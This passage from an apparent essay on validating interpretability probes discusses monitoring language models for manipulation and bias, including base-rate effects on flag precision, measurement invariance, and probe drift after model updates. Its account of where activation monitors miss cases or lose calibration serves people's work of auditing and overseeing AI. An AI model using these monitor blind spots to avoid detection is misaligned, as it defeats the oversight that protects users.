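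Kane's example is an algebra test that places students in a calculus course or a remedial one. This use assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra reliably, and that the cutoff separates students who are ready from those who aren't. It also assumes that the remedial course works, because even a perfectly accurate test would be useless for placement if the course taught nothing. The college must also believe that reducing failures is worth the cost of a second course, which is a value judgment.

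Not everyone would count all of this as validity. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that the word has come to cover two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for using it. The distinction is useful for probes, because a score could measure manipulation well and blocking every reply above some threshold could still be a bad policy. But the policy needs a defence whether or not we call that defence validity. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework for medical education, treats the decisions based on a score as the most important part of the argument.

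### From comparing texts to flagging replies

Suppose a political scientist uses an ideology probe to study whether senators' speeches moved right on economic policy over a decade. She can tolerate large random errors in the scores of individual speeches. If the random error in one score has a standard deviation of 1, the error in the average of 400 scores has a standard deviation of only 0.05. But averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. If the score rises with anger and speeches became angrier over the decade, the averages will drift right even if the senators' positions didn't change. Her most doubtful assumption is that the score tracks ideology in the same way throughout the decade, so she should have coders rate the ideology of a sample of speeches from each year and check that the relation between the score and their ratings stays the same.

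An auditor who reports that one model is more prejudiced than another needs more evidence, because her claim is about how the models behave. She assumes that the score predicts behaviour, that her prompts resemble real use, and that the scale means the same in both models. The first assumption is doubtful because Fuentes and Mueller found a gap between models' internal scores and their answers. It would be simpler to have people rate both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The probe is worth adding only if it predicts something those ratings miss, such as biased answers to prompts outside the sample.

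A company that flags manipulative replies during deployment acts on one reply at a time, so even random errors do not average out. The company needs a score threshold, a known error rate at that threshold in real conversations, and a response to flags that does more good than harm.

### When manipulation is rare

Suppose a manipulation probe flags 95% of manipulative replies (a sensitivity of 95%) and 5% of other replies (a specificity of 95%). If one reply in 1,000 is manipulative, 100,000 replies include 100 manipulative ones, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of the 5,090 flags, about 2%, are correct.

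| Manipulative share of replies | Flags per 100,000 replies | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 47,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 14,000 | 9,500 | 68% |
| 1% | 5,900 | 950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 5,090 | 95 | 2% |

The AUROC is the same in every row because it is the probability that a random manipulative reply scores higher than a random harmless one, which doesn't depend on how common each kind is. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, this probe has an AUROC of 0.99. If the company sets a stricter threshold that flags only 0.1% of the harmless replies, the same probe catches 58 of the 100 manipulative ones and raises about 100 false alarms, so the share of its flags that are correct rises to 37%.

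Two probes with the same AUROC can also differ greatly in usefulness. Probe A ranks 95 of the 100 manipulative replies above everything else and the other five below everything else. Probe B ranks 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless replies at the top, then all 100 manipulative ones, then the rest. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. An auditor with time to read 95 replies will find 95 manipulative ones with A and none with B. She should therefore compare probes by the share of manipulative replies each catches at the number of false alarms she has time to check.

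She also needs to know how the probe performs on harmless texts that resemble harmful ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested five probes for harmful requests, which had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad set of examples. On a set of closely matched harmful and harmless requests, the AUROCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. With its threshold unchanged, each probe flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests. These requests were deliberately hard cases, so the false-alarm rate in ordinary use should be lower. But honest sales pitches and urgent, truthful warnings are hard cases for a manipulation probe, and they are common.

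Rarity also complicates audits that count flags. If the share of manipulative replies doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the share of flagged replies rises only from 5.09% to 5.18%. An increase in the false-alarm rate from 5% to 5.1% would have about the same effect. An auditor who compares two models by their flags therefore has to know that the probe has the same error rates on both.

### Comparing models, languages and years

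Psychologists call this requirement *measurement invariance*. A score has it if the score is related to the construct in the same way in every group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) treats it as a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations, including comparisons between people and language models. In the simplest case,

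score = a + b × construct + error

*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of the European Social Survey, describes three levels of invariance. *Configural invariance* requires the same items to measure the construct in each group. *Metric invariance* also requires the same slope, b, so that one more unit of the construct raises the score by the same amount in every group. *Scalar invariance* requires the same intercept, a, as well, and researchers can safely compare group averages only at this level.

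Suppose an ideology probe has b = 1 in both English and German, but a = 0 in English and a = 2 in German. Two equally conservative speeches, one in each language, might then score 4 and 6. A researcher can still compare speeches within each language, but on a shared scale every German speech will be two points too far to the right. The zero point in Tam's work shifts in the same way between tweets and prompts. The problem also arises in human surveys. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* found metric but not scalar invariance between Turkish- and English-speaking samples, so it could compare relationships between variables but advises caution about differences in averages.

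A check of rankings can miss this problem. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Invariance*, part of an online framework for judging claims about how neural networks work internally, treats a rank correlation above 0.9 between two settings as strong invariance. But if texts that score 1, 2 and 3 in one language score 3, 4 and 5 in another, the rank correlation is perfect although the averages differ by two points. The framework also recommends testing whether individual items behave differently between settings, which is closer to what comparing averages requires.

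Some social scientists consider strict invariance too demanding. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports that Christian Welzel rejects the requirement and that another analysis found his index of emancipative values fails it across countries. Relaxing the requirement is easier to defend in a study of broad correlations than in a system that flags individuals, where a higher value of *a* for one group directly produces more flags for that group.

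*GYROval* cites a study that used 29 psychological questionnaires to measure how much 56 models tend to agree with opposite statements. Scores on items worded for and against a trait correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 in people, but at +0.61 to +0.81 in the models. A match between a probe and a model's questionnaire answers may therefore reflect this tendency rather than the trait the questionnaire is named for. Translation can also change models' scores. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites deviations of 5% to 20% across translations of the same item.

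Updating a model can make its probes outdated. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that further training usually preserved the distinction a probe was monitoring but moved its direction, and that retraining the probe recovered most of the lost performance. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that, in one set of tests, refitting the probe after an update changed its AUROC by a median of no more than 0.01, but the old threshold no longer gave the intended false-alarm rate. A company that monitored only AUROC would have missed the change in false alarms.

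Probes lose more performance when they are moved to a different model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes activations by their similarity to shared reference inputs, so that different models can use one probe. On a dataset of harmful content, probes tested on the model they came from detected 82.0% of the positive examples at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Transferred probes detected 55.4%, or 63.5% after calibration.

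These tests cover harmful content, refusals and private information, which are easier to label than manipulation or prejudice. For a disputed social concept, each kind of transfer needs a separate check.

| What changes | Check before comparing scores |
|---|---|
| Model or model version | Refit the direction on the same contrast set, run the same labelled texts through both models, and reset the threshold on new harmless texts |
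| Language | Have native speakers write new examples and local coders rate them, then compare the scores of texts with equal ratings |
| Population | Compare average scores and false-alarm rates for texts by different groups that coders rate as equal |
| Period | Have coders rate recent texts, and check whether the old relation between ratings and scores still holds |

All coders need to use the same definition. If American coders define "right-wing" by taxes and Hungarian coders by national identity, the check will compare two constructs.

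### Proposals for matching claims to evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) matches claims to evidence with a three-step ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first step covers associations, which a probe can establish. The second covers the effects of interventions such as steering. The third covers counterfactuals, such as whether a certain change would have made a model refuse a particular request that it answered.

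In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. The researchers inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes", and acknowledge that some of these verbs may just be conventional in the field.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose that researchers say whether a claim is causal, explain how the evidence identifies the cause, list the assumptions, test at least one, and describe how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. None of the ten papers in their first audit had a section devoted to such assumptions. Their proposal resembles Kane's but covers causal claims rather than decisions.

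Mechanistic Validity divides the evidence into five types: whether the concept is coherent, whether the instrument is trustworthy, whether the evidence is causal, whether the result generalises, and whether the written interpretation goes beyond the result. A claim is only as strong as its weakest type of evidence. Researchers must also state in advance which result would count against the claim, including the metric, threshold and dataset. For an ideology probe, that result could be a correlation below 0.3 within either party among newly elected legislators.

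All three proposals hold that success on one kind of test doesn't justify a different kind of claim. The causal ladder, though, leaves out the main difficulty with disputed concepts. A researcher can reach the top step for a "prejudice" direction without learning whether it represents antipathy or stereotyping. Joshi and colleagues note that interpretability research lacks true labels for concepts, but they don't discuss cases where people disagree about what the true label would be.

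Mechanistic Validity applies its framework to a contested construct in *Gender Bias Circuits*, which argues that methods for removing gender bias also remove knowledge that a model needs, for example to work out whom a pronoun refers to. It concludes that "gender bias" may not be coherent enough to have its own mechanism. The evidence is mixed, since Shan and Mueller's *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* found that removing selected sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B reduced stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognising demographic groups.

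A concept can be coherent even if its representation in a model overlaps completely with that of another concept. Knowing that most nurses are women is different from assuming that a particular nurse is a woman, and people can label texts for each. If a model handles both with the same components, researchers may be unable to remove one without the other.

None of the proposals includes a procedure for choosing among rival definitions. A simple addition would be to report results separately under each major definition.

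### Who chooses the definition and who gets flagged

Kane, following Messick, includes the intended and unintended outcomes of using a test, and the values people attach to them, among the assumptions behind its use. Suppose an employer uses a "fairness" probe to audit a model that gives advice about bonuses. If the probe's positive examples all describe equal shares, it will score advice to pay people according to their contribution as unfair. An audit that reports only a drop in "fairness" presents the employer's view of pay as a technical result. Labeling the score "support for equal shares" would show that the employer had chosen one view of fair pay.

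Auditors face a similar choice when they set the zero point of a political scale. If they define neutrality as the midpoint between the two main American parties, a reply in favour of public health insurance may count as left-leaning. In a country where every large party supports public insurance, the same reply could be near the centre. Companies that audit their own models also have an incentive to choose a definition under which the models do well. Publishing the definition and the contrast set before computing any scores would limit this, especially if the people affected can comment and the company also reports results under a definition its critics prefer.

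An average false-alarm rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose harmless messages have normally distributed scores and the threshold flags 5% of them. If harmless messages in one dialect score half a standard deviation higher for reasons unrelated to manipulation, the probe will flag about 13% of them. Klein's toxicity probes had a similar fault with comments about Muslims and LGBTQ people. Auditors should therefore report both false alarms and missed cases separately for each group. Missed cases matter because a probe that rarely detects manipulation in Turkish gives Turkish speakers less protection.

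### An imperfect score as one signal among several

A probe can still be useful for deciding which replies people should read even if only 2% of its flags are correct. In the earlier example, reviewers would expect to find about five manipulative replies among 5,090 chosen at random, but would find 95 among the 5,090 that were flagged. If a flag only leads a person to read the reply, a false alarm wastes a few minutes and intrudes somewhat on the user's privacy. If the system automatically blocks every flagged reply, it blocks 4,995 harmless ones.

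A second signal can improve the result if it makes different mistakes. Suppose another test also has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, and its errors are unrelated to the probe's. If the company acts only when both flag a reply, it catches 90 of the 100 manipulative replies with about 250 false alarms, so 27% of its flags are correct. But if both tests react to emotional language, the second might repeat half of the probe's false alarms, leaving about 2,500, and only 3% of the flags would be correct. A language model that judges the text is a weak second signal if it also labelled the probe's training examples. User complaints or a check of the facts, such as whether only two gym places were really left, are more likely to fail in different ways.

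Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic position that judges interpretability methods by how well they perform on carefully chosen tasks. They object that success on such a task may not carry over to others unless it rules out explanations that work only on that task. The pragmatic position is most convincing for a review queue, because reviewers continually check how many flags are correct.

The company can't tell from those decisions how many manipulative replies the probe misses. In the example, it misses five among 94,910 unflagged replies, so reviewers would have to read about 19,000 of them to find one. The company can instead insert test conversations with known labels into the stream and count how many the probe catches. This measures sensitivity only for the forms of manipulation in the test conversations. If those conversations all use guilt or false urgency, the company won't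 know how often the probe misses flattery.
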